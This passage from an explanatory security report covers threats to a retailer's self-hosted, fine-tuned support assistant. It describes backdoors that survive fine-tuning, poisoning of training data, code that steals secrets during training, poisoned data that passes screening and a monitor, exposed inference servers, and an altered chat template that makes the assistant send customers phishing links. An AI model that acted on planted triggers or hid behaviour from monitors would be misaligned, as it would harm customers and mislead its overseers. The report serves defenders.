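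In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to search for a better trigger. They found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while theirs kept more than 99%. A trigger found this way is likely to be an odd string that no shopper would type, so an attacker would have to put it in front of the assistant some other way, perhaps in a product review. Zhan and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it works with a trigger the attacker has already chosen.

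A developer is unlikely to detect a backdoor by measuring a model's accuracy on its intended task. *MetaBackdoor* describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning.

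An adapter like the retailer's can counteract a backdoor in the base model, but it doesn't change the base weights. If the engineers unload the adapter, the backdoor returns at full strength. If they train a new adapter from the same base every few months, they start each time with a fully working backdoor.

Training aimed at the backdoor works much better. Training a model on 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 examples nearly removed it, according to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*. But the defender has to know the trigger. For cases where the trigger is unknown, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports some success with planting a known backdoor and then training it out, in the hope of removing the unknown one too.

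### Demonstrations and real cases

Every example in this section so far comes from researchers, and there is no well-documented case of a criminal using a backdoor in a language model's weights against a business. One backdoored version of a Qwen coding model is on Hugging Face under the heading *Backdoored Model*. On Hugging Face's advice, Dong and colleagues checked a platform for reporting vulnerabilities and found no reports of malicious adapters.

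This is less reassuring than the low counts of malicious pickle files and chat templates. Scanners can check those files for suspicious content, so researchers have been able to search a whole hub, but nobody has done the equivalent for weights. A working backdoor is also hard to notice, since the only sign is an odd reply in the few conversations that contain the trigger.

Even so, such attacks are probably rare. Criminals already do well with setup scripts that steal passwords within minutes, whereas with a backdoor they have to wait for the right organisation to deploy the model and the right person to type the trigger. But backdoor attacks cost under $50, so they could quickly become more common if the easier methods stopped working.

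Security specialists disagree about how much open weights add to the danger. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that even with the weights in hand, people can barely predict what a model will do. In reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so it cannot affect anyone who sticks to the official release. That is right about altered copies, but sticking to the official release offers no protection if the original developer's training data was poisoned. The argument also doesn't cover the retailer, whose engineers chose a quantized copy. Quantizing a model changes its hash, so their copy would not match the official release even if nobody had tampered with it. They could avoid the problem by downloading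 the publisher's own weights, checking the hash, and quantizing the model themselves.

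## Fine-tuning on internal data

The retailer's own fine-tuning probably won't remove a backdoor that came with the download, and it can create problems that the original model didn't have. Customers write half of the training data, the data contains private information, and the training may run code that a stranger wrote.

### From support ticket to new model

Turning tickets into a new version of the assistant takes seven steps, and different people can affect each one.

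| Step | What happens at the retailer | Who can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | An engineer exports closed tickets from the support system | Any customer, and the employees who answer them |
| Clean | A script removes duplicates, email signatures and, ideally, personal details | Whoever writes the script |
| Label | Staff or contractors mark the replies worth learning from and rewrite poor ones | The contractors, or an AI model that does the marking for them |
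| Train | Software reads the examples and produces an adapter | The engineers, the publisher of any code that came with the model, and the author of any public dataset they add |
| Merge | The engineers combine the adapter with the base weights | Anyone who can write to the folder that holds the files |
| Evaluate | The engineers try the new version on tickets they kept out of training | Everyone who could affect the tickets |
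| Release | The engineers copy the new version to the inference server | Anyone with access to the server |

Evaluation may not detect poisoning if the test tickets come from the same export as the training tickets. The test set will then contain the same kind of planted examples, with the attacker's replies in place of correct answers, so a model that has learned those replies would score slightly better. Natanzi and Tang list private test sets, kept apart from the training data, among the defences against poisoning. The retailer's staff could write a few hundred test questions and answers themselves.

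Once the adapter is merged into the base model, no separate file shows what the training changed. The engineers should keep the adapter and a dated copy of the exact training set, or nobody will be able to work out later which example caused the assistant to give a bad answer.

### How outsiders get examples into the training set

A customer who wants to plant a backdoor can put the trigger in their own half of a training example, but the attacker's answer has to appear in the other half, the employee's reply. The customer might get an employee to repeat a web address by asking them to confirm it. Email replies also often quote the message they answer, and a poorly written cleaning script can leave the quoted text in the employee's half. If the retailer also trains on chats with the assistant, a visitor can prompt it to give a bad answer and then rate that answer highly. These routes are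 inferred from how support systems work, not drawn from reported attacks.

Contractors are better placed to poison the data because whoever rewrites or labels the examples can control both halves of each one. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested the effect of wrong labels by fine-tuning two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to sort invented security alerts into harmless and malicious. They started with a clean dataset of 1,000 alerts, 850 of them harmless, then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. When tested on 100 more of Alice's malicious alerts, both poisoned models classified every one as harmless.

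Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment is good evidence that a labeller can do damage, but weaker evidence that the damage would stay hidden, because a careful team would have noticed how poorly the poisoned models performed. They classified 82.7% of the validation alerts correctly, compared with 96% for the Llama model and 86% for the Qwen model after clean training. A program that labelled every alert harmless would have scored about 85%. Karlsen and Eilertsen also don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, so the blind spot may not be limited to Alice.

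Engineers sometimes add a public dataset to preserve a model's general abilities or make up for a shortage of tickets. The dataset's author writes both the prompt and the response in every example, and can supply thousands of examples.

### How many tickets an attacker would need

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 tickets a month and has an archive of 60,000. For the first version of the assistant, the engineers pick 5,000 tickets at random. For later versions, they use all 3,000 tickets from the previous three months. An attacker who needs k poisoned examples in the training set must file roughly this many tickets:

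F = (k × N) / (n × s)

N is the number of tickets available, n is the number the engineers use, and s is the share of the attacker's tickets that get the reply the attacker wants and survive cleaning. The table uses values of k from published experiments and shows the attacker's best case, in which every ticket works (s = 1).

| Poisoned examples needed | Tickets to file, first version | Tickets to file, later versions |
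|---|---|---|
| 10 (Paxton-Fear, insecure code) | 120 | 10 |
| 15 (ProjectDiscovery, smaller model) | 180 | 15 |
| 100 (Karlsen and Eilertsen) | 1,200 | 100 |
| 125 (ProjectDiscovery, larger model) | 1,500 | 125 |
| 250 (Souly and colleagues, training from scratch) | 3,000 | 250 |

Most employees won't write what the attacker wants. If one ticket in five works, getting 100 examples into a later version takes 500 tickets in three months. That is more than five a day at a company that normally receives about 33 a day, and somebody would probably notice. Getting 15 examples in would take 75 tickets, or less than one a day, which would probably go unnoticed.

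The poison counts are the weakest part of this estimate because none comes from a customer support model. The calculation also assumes that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors with a trigger. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Phantom Transfer* for an attack that gives a model a hidden preference. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A customer could hardly write 40% of the retailer's tickets, but a contractor or the publisher of a public dataset might supply that much.

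The retailer can make ticket poisoning much harder with little effort. If the engineers drew 3,000 tickets at random from the whole archive for each new version, instead of using the latest 3,000, the attacker would have to file 20 times as many poisoned tickets. Limiting the number of examples from each customer would force the attacker to keep opening accounts.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

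Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if none of the training examples are malicious. A chat model declines harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and fine-tuning changes that behaviour. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary instruction data made them more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful examples. This is probably because ordinary instruction data, like support tickets, contains almost no refusals, so the model is trained almost entirely to answer.

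A small amount of harmful data has a much stronger effect. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues mixed small amounts of harmful data into ordinary training sets for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they combined the harmful data with wording designed to defeat safeguards, the model refused fewer than 4% of harmful requests, even though OpenAI's systems had screened the training data. An old ticket archive could accidentally contain a few harmful examples, such as replies in which an employee gave out another customer's address.

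More recent experiments measured related changes rather than refusals. Before fine-tuning, Karlsen and Eilertsen's two models never mistook one of Alice's malicious alerts for a harmless one. After training on correctly labelled data, the Llama model did so 20% of the time and the Qwen model 71%. The original models were only about 18% accurate, which suggests that they called nearly everything malicious. But the result fits the explanation for lost refusals, since most of the training examples had the answer "harmless" and the models became less cautious.

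Mixing good examples into the training data doesn't necessarily make a model safer. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. They then asked the model general questions under that prompt and counted harmful or hostile answers. The rate was 6.7%, not far above the original model's 4.3%. When they replaced 80% of the cheating examples with the original model's own answers under a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate was only 4.5% under the normal prompt, so testing only with that prompt would have missed the change.

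The retailer could still add examples of employees politely declining requests, since its tickets contain few of them, but it would have to test whether they help. Fine-tuning could also weaken the system prompt's ban on promising refunds. Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests, which send the model the same forbidden requests before and after each round of training. A filter on the assistant's replies is also useful because fine-tuning doesn't change it.

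### How private data gets out

A fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data word for word. Customer support tickets contain names, addresses and order numbers, and sometimes card details that customers should never have sent. If a model fine-tuned on these tickets runs a website's assistant, any visitor could type the beginning of a sentence that resembles one from a ticket, and the assistant might complete it with a real customer's data.

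ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes research in which attackers could recover gigabytes of training data from models including ChatGPT and the openly released Pythia. According to Natanzi and Tang, rare, duplicated or over-represented text is the most likely to be extracted. For the retailer, a password that staff pasted into hundreds of replies is therefore a bigger worry than one customer's phone number.

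Measurements in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) support this. The researchers placed invented secrets, such as keys and phone numbers, in the training data for a model with 3 billion parameters, then tried to extract them. An earlier kind of attack, which prepares a model's weights to memorise private data, recovered none of them. The test counted only exact recoveries, so it doesn't rule out partial leaks.

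An attacker who can add training examples may be able to increase the chance that a model discloses sensitive data. ITPro mentions a study by Google and three universities which found that carefully planted examples can cause such disclosure. A customer who can add examples to an assistant's training data could therefore try both to poison the assistant and to extract other customers' details.

The best protection is to remove private details before training, because a model can't repeat details that weren't in its training data. OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter can do this, though no automatic filter will catch everything. The retailer can also plant a few made-up card numbers, known as canaries, in the training data and try to get the assistant to repeat them. If it does, real numbers are probably at risk too.

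### Stealing secrets with tampered model code

Li and colleagues' own attack recovered nearly all the secrets. The attacker publishes a model with altered Python code that runs when the engineers load and train the model. The retailer could lose its data even if it fine-tuned on a computer with no internet connection, because the secrets leave later, inside the finished model.

As the training examples pass through the model, the hidden code searches for text formatted like a password, access key or phone number. It numbers each match and creates an extra training example that pairs a coded question with the secret. It repeats these examples until the model has memorised them, while keeping their effect out of the training statistics the engineers monitor. After the retailer launches the assistant, the attacker types the coded questions into the chat window one by one. Each answer includes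 a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up.

| Training data | Approximate number of planted secrets | Secrets recovered exactly | Loss of quality on the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 170 | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 400 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Business email | 850 | 99.1% | 2.9% |

Training took 13.8% longer, which an engineer could easily blame on something else. Without the repetition, recovery in one test on the medical data fell from 99.75% to zero, which is more evidence that a model rarely memorises a random string it has seen only once. Success also fell sharply once the planted secrets made up more than about 0.67% of the training text.

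Four standard code scanners raised no alerts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro inspected the code 20 times without mentioning poisoning or data extraction. Meta's Llama Guard, used to filter the assistant's replies, stopped most of the secrets in plain form, but 94% got past it when the attack encoded them first.

All of these results come from a single 3-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues write that the attack also works on larger models, but they give no figures. They also say in the abstract that the attack gets past differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. In their experiment, however, this defence cut recovery to zero. They argue that it would also stop a model from learning much that is new, but they do not give complete figures. A retailer that wants its assistant to learn a house style might find that limit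 acceptable, but would have to test it.

A simpler defence is to avoid running code from a model's publisher. This rules out nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face, which require such code. The retailer can probably manage without them, because standard software supports most well-known small chat models. Deleting passwords and keys from the tickets would also leave much less to steal.

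### How well screening works

Screening means checking the training examples and removing suspicious ones before training. It can catch obvious problems, such as a reply that contains an unfamiliar web address, but researchers have found several ways around it.

Draganov and colleagues told a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer many general questions briefly. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable affection for it. The rest looked like ordinary short answers, such as who wrote *Jane Eyre*. They then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked for their favourites in 50 different ways. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 74% of the time, while models trained on clean answers never did.

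None of the 11 screening methods tested consistently stopped the attack, including one that used an AI model that was given the exact details of the attack and its target, and another that had a different model reword every answer. For the retailer, the most realistic result would be an assistant that favours one brand. A scam link is less likely, because a model would struggle to learn an exact web address from data that never contains it. For the same reason, it is still worth checking every link in the training replies against a list of the retailer's own addresses.

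An attacker can also practise against the screening system. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had their Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise on the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. An outsider would not know which checks the retailer uses. The retailer also has an advantage over an AI company, because fiction and role-play have no place in a support archive and a simple rule could remove them.

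Clarke and colleagues found that checking each batch of data separately, a common practice, can miss behavior that a model learns only when batches are combined. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on the first 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

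The clean lists seem to strengthen the backdoor by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so the model has no reason to connect the hidden trait with the name. The clean data has the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

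L is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a is the model's resistance to connecting the trait with the task, and c is its resistance to connecting the trait with the trigger. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The researchers chose these values for illustration, so the good fit makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

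Suppose a contractor gives the retailer a poisoned batch in which every customer uses the same unusual greeting. The engineers might train a trial model on that batch, find nothing wrong, and mix it with their own tickets, which would supply the contrast. The experiments covered only small models, but most used adapters, so they are close to the retailer's setup. The attacks also needed a fair amount of poison, about 500 examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones in the German test. The engineers should therefore test the model trained on the complete mixture, and could try removing greetings, tags and other marks that identify a batch's source. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such marks but have not tested whether it works.

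Screening will sometimes fail, so it helps to be able to trace a bad answer back to its cause. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a university project that starts from insecure code a model has written. It summarises the flaw, finds the 500 most similar files in the training data, and asks a language model which of them contain the same flaw. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples, and removing the files it identified nearly eliminated the backdoor. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. The researchers built it for code, and it would need changes to work on support tickets. It also works only if a customer or employee reports the bad answer and the company has kept its training data.

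## Unsecured servers and flaws in the software that runs models

An attacker who can connect to the retailer's inference server can target the finished model directly, without poisoning its training data or getting engineers to download a malicious file. Some popular inference servers accept commands from anyone who can reach them.

### What the server exposes

An inference server listens for requests at a numbered port on a computer's network address. At the retailer, the website passes each customer's message through any filter, adds the system prompt and sends the text to the inference server. Only the website needs to reach that server. An outsider who can connect directly to the server bypasses any filter and the system prompt.

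The outsider may also be able to manage the server, because Ollama receives chat and management requests through the same port and requires no login for either. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can list, use and copy its models, load others and create new ones.

Many organisations run other software alongside the model, and this software often holds more secrets than the model does. Open WebUI provides a chat page and stores users' conversations. Engineers use workflow builders such as Flowise, Langflow and n8n to connect a model to documents and tools by drawing a diagram. Gateways such as LiteLLM and Bifrost pass requests from a company's applications to several models and store the access keys for any models the company pays for.

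Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, read the source code of AI tools for Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, and found that many did not enable a login on a fresh installation. Some put the first visitor straight into an account that controls the whole application. Marr blames the rush to adopt AI and developers who put ease of use ahead of security. The lack of a login matters less for Ollama as long as nobody changes its default setting, which accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

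### How a test server reaches the internet

Suppose the retailer's engineers run Ollama on one machine for their staff trial and the chat page on another. The two can't communicate until someone sets Ollama to accept connections from other machines, and SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that this takes a single configuration change. On an office network, a firewall will probably still keep strangers out, but on a rented cloud machine with a public address, the same change can open the server to the whole internet.

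Docker, a popular tool for packaging and running software, makes this mistake easier to make. Ollama's own Docker example publishes the port on all of the machine's network addresses, according to Cornelißen, and Docker routes that traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. The engineers could block the port in ufw, see the rule listed, and still be running a public server. They can avoid this by publishing the port only on the machine's local address. If another machine needs access, they can use a private network or put the server behind a proxy that requires a login. Ollama's sample proxy configuration only forwards requests, so the engineers have to add the login themselves.

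Attackers can find even a small company's exposed server, because services such as Shodan and Censys scan the internet and publish searchable lists of what they find. Pillar Security, the company that tested altered chat templates, recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attempts began within hours of a server appearing in scan results. Strangers therefore have time to find a server that is exposed only for a two-week trial.

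### What the scans counted

SentinelOne and Censys, which both sell security services, ran the longest scan and published the results in January 2026. Over 293 days, mostly in 2025, they found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. Of these servers, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelOne estimates that the persistent core is about 23,000 servers.

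Others have counted Ollama servers and got very different results. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, used Shodan's listings. The security company Cyera estimated the number while publicising a flaw in Ollama, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). Rapid7, another security company, looked at servers whose model lists anyone could read.

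| Who counted | When | What they counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Every server seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Intruder | Published March 2026 | Servers at web addresses with names typical of AI services | More than 5,200 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Servers listed on Shodan | About 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimated servers reachable from the internet | More than 300,000 |
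| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Servers with a readable model list | 7,675 |

The table does not show that the problem shrank during 2026. A count over 293 days includes machines that were online only briefly, and it may count a home computer several times if its internet provider changes its address. The result also depends on which ports a scanner checks. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that most Ollama servers at the hosting companies Hetzner and OVH used the standard port, while most at Amazon did not. A scan of only that port would miss most of Amazon's.

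The figure of one million exposed AI services that Intruder's scan became known for is the number of services scanned, not the number without protection. The company searched public records of website security certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or were linked to popular AI tools. It found just over two million hosts, with about one million services to scan, and then checked whether particular tools let visitors in without a login.

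| Software | Servers found | Servers without a login | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | More than 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | More than 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | More than 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

These four tools account for 1,793 open servers, though Intruder also found smaller tools without a login. Open WebUI requires an account unless the operator turns that off, and almost every copy had a login. Default settings seem to matter a great deal, though different kinds of people may also install different tools.

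Marr compares the 31% for Ollama with 18% in a Cisco study from September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. The comparison is weak evidence of a trend, because Intruder chose its servers by name.

The third widely reported figure comes from the company Mysterium VPN. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (network addresses where software accepts requests) and that only 2% had an HTTP login, the kind a web server requires before it shows anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open to anyone, because an application can show a public page that asks for a password, or accept a connection but reject requests that lack a key.

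Adding the totals would count many servers more than once, since one Ollama server could appear in every scan. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of companies at risk. In SentinelOne's data, 56% of the servers were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers, and between 16% and 19% could not be classified. One company can run dozens of servers, and some of the servers are decoys set up by researchers. Nobody knows how many inference servers sit safely on private networks, so the retailer can't work out its odds of exposure from the scans.

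They are better evidence of what a stranger finds after connecting. According to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, SentinelOne and Censys could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. On at least 201 servers, the prompt used a standard wording that tells the model to ignore its safety training. About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call tools.

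### Flaws in the software

A server that requires a login can still have a flaw that lets an attacker in. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 publicly listed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. Nearly half of those with a severity score were rated high or critical. Part of the increase probably comes from more people writing AI software and looking for flaws in it.

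In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language-model software. The most common flaw, in 24 advisories, was code injection, where a program runs an outsider's text as code. They found no new type of coding flaw specific to language models. This helps the retailer, whose engineers already know the ordinary kinds. But about one in five of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

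Unsafe deserialization appeared in 22 advisories, including one for vLLM. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored or transmitted data, and the code in a malicious pickle file runs during this process. If a server deserializes incoming requests, an attacker can send malicious data to it directly, without persuading an engineer to load a file.

Memory errors are most common in fast, low-level code such as llama.cpp. A GGUF file includes numbers that give the position and length of each block of weights. If the program doesn't check them, a malformed file can make it read or write outside the memory set aside for the file. Reading outside that memory can reveal other data, and writing outside it can crash the program or let an attacker run code, even if the file contains no code.

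Researchers presented ten such flaws in llama.cpp at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, in August 2026. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026) describes them as critical. Many other programs build on llama.cpp, so a flaw in it can also affect their users. SentinelOne found one 4-bit format on 48% of the Ollama servers it observed, and warns that a flaw in how software handles a widely used format could affect a large share of them at once.

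The Ollama flaw found by Cyera, nicknamed "Bleeding Llama", involved reading memory. According to ThaiCERT, an attacker could send a model file without logging in, and if the file's stated sizes went past its real end, Ollama would read on into its own memory. Versions from 0.17.1 onwards are not vulnerable, but an older copy that an engineer installed for a trial and forgot about would still be.

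Few of the advisories concern memory errors, and these are not among the ten most common types of flaw. Most of the advisories cover Python and JavaScript packages, and those languages manage memory automatically. The study therefore probably understates the danger of memory errors for an organisation that uses llama.cpp.

Template injection happens when a program inserts an outsider's text into a template and then runs the template, so that any template code in the text runs too. This differs from the attack in which an altered chat template adds hidden instructions. Shifat and colleagues cite a template injection flaw in spacy-llm, a Python package for text processing, that let an attacker run any code on the server.

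Software with a missing access check never verifies whether users are allowed to do what they ask. *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two flaws that the security company Check Point found in LiteLLM. One let users with few privileges take control as administrators, and the other leaked the keys to paid AI services. *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a worse flaw that let anyone run commands on the machine if the operator had left the management login off. Bifrost 2.1.0 fixes the flaw.

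Some servers require a key but accept one that is public. LiteLLM's documentation contains an example administrator key, and the security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). Software updates don't fix this, because the operators copied the example key and never changed it.

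Criminals have exploited some such flaws. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited a LiteLLM flaw in one of the break-ins that Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant studied. Rapid7 found signs of attempted attacks on Ollama. The model lists of 55 open servers contained disguised paths to sensitive files, a technique similar to the one for exploiting a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 does not know which versions those servers ran or whether anyone obtained the files.

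These tools need frequent updates to keep up with new flaws. Marr sampled online copies of one AI tool and found serious known flaws in more than 90% of them. Within a week, somebody had published a new flaw that let attackers run code, and every copy was vulnerable to it.

### Using the computing power

Theft of computing power, often called LLMjacking, is the best-documented abuse. In the campaign that Pillar recorded, one system searched for open servers, another tested them, and a marketplace called silver.inc resold the access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Other attackers use the models to commit further crimes. On 12 June 2026 the security company Sysdig saw someone connect an exposed Ollama server to an automated hacking tool, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools*. The tool used the model to reason about its attacks,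 match targets with known flaws and write code to exploit them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec found an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

A thief who used the retailer's single graphics card would slow down the assistant and add to the electricity bill. The cost can be far higher if the thief gains access to an account for paid models. Help Net Security reports bills of up to $1 million, and the victims in 2026 included retailers. In one case, an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

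An organisation's in-house server may still be connected to an Ollama cloud account. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so the number of signed-in servers is unknown.

### Reading conversations and stealing keys

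Ollama doesn't store messages, so an outsider who reaches only the inference server can't read old chats. The chat page in front of it can expose them. Marr found one that showed a user's whole conversation history, including questions about old business software that suggested the user was at a company rather than a hobbyist.

The clearest evidence of large-scale theft involves hosting companies. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing a different fake secret, such as an Amazon cloud key. Each secret went to only one provider, so if someone used a key, Moore knew where it had leaked. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports signs of compromise at three or more providers, with attackers reusing hundreds of the keys, some within hours. OpenRouter dropped three providers in response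 and removed 125 endpoints from its list of services that promise not to keep customers' prompts, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

Moore recommends running models in-house where possible, but an in-house system could leak in the same way. Some of the stolen requests had been rejected before they reached a model, which suggests that the thieves were copying text as it entered the provider's system. A gateway such as LiteLLM handles incoming text in a company's own system, so an attacker who controlled it could probably read everything that passed through.

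Retrieval could expose internal documents too. Rapid7 found that 28% of the open servers had embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. It suspects that many were connected to company files. SentinelOne argues that an outsider could ask such a system to summarise a project plan. This is possible but not documented. At the retailer, the search component is separate from the inference server, so an outsider would have to reach both.

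Mandiant has handled cases of key theft. In tests, Wiz used the example administrator key to obtain providers' keys and, through some gateways, access to the company's cloud account. Intruder found chatbot software that displayed its keys in plain text. Flowise hides stored keys from visitors, but an outsider who opens an unprotected workflow could still use the tools connected with those keys.

### Changing the instructions or the model

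Outsiders have changed open servers. Rapid7 found signs of strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined (54.8%). On 3,091 of them, the model list contained names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address instead of a known hub. Whoever runs that address learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to the outside world. The security company GreyNoise saw attackers trying to trigger similar outgoing connections, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*. Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had probably not looked.

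These changes look like tests of access. None of the scans found a stranger's instructions in an assistant that was answering a company's customers, but they would probably have missed them, because a list of model names doesn't show whether the model behind a name has been changed. Rewriting a live assistant is therefore possible but not documented.

Changing a model's instructions would not be hard on an open server. insecurestack showed on a private test server that an outsider could create a model with any system prompt. The damage depends on where the organisation keeps its own prompt. If the retailer's website sends the system prompt with every message, the prompt is safe from someone who controls only the inference server. If the engineers saved it in Ollama as part of the model, an outsider could replace it with instructions that would apply to every customer, such as one to add a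 malicious link to each reply.

An exposed workflow in Flowise, a workflow builder, can let an attacker edit the system prompt, choice of model, document sources and tools on one screen. Marr found more than 90 exposed systems for managing AI agents in sectors including government, marketing and finance. One belonged to a chatbot provider and revealed the instructions behind several businesses' assistants. An attacker could have altered the replies of all those assistants, though Marr reports no sign that anyone did.

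Replacing the model would be harder to spot than changing its instructions, which engineers can read. An attacker with management access could load a backdoored copy under the name the website already requests, so nothing on the website would need to change. The replacement would survive a restart, and any checks the retailer made before launch would not cover it. To detect it, the engineers would have to compare the running model's hash with one they recorded at installation and stored somewhere other than the server.

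## Malicious links and other attacks on customers through the assistant's replies

An attacker who has altered the retailer's model, chat template or system prompt can profit by making the assistant give customers a link to a page that steals their passwords. The assistant can also give out such a link when nobody has altered any of these, because a document it reads may contain the link or the model may make it up.

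### From an altered file to a stolen password

Suppose the engineers chose a quantized copy whose uploader had added a few lines to the chat template. When a customer's message mentions a delivery, those lines add an instruction for the model to end its answer with a link to an address the attacker owns, which differs from the retailer's by one hyphen.

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The search component finds the delivery page, and the model correctly answers that standard orders take three to five working days. It then tells the customer to sign in to confirm the delivery address and gives the malicious link. The customer is more likely to trust this request because the delivery estimate is correct.

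At this point the link is only text. The chat window, ordinary web software that the engineers wrote or installed, makes it clickable. Many chat windows interpret Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can attach a web address to any words. The customer sees an underlined phrase such as "Confirm your delivery" in the retailer's colours and would have to hover over it to see where it leads.

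The link opens a copy of the retailer's login page. When the customer types an email address and password, the page saves both and forwards the customer to the real site, where the order is on its way as promised. The attacker can now log in, read the customer's home address and past orders, and perhaps buy goods with a saved card. If the customer uses the same password for email, the attacker may be able to reset the passwords of other accounts.

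### Why the reply gets past the usual protections

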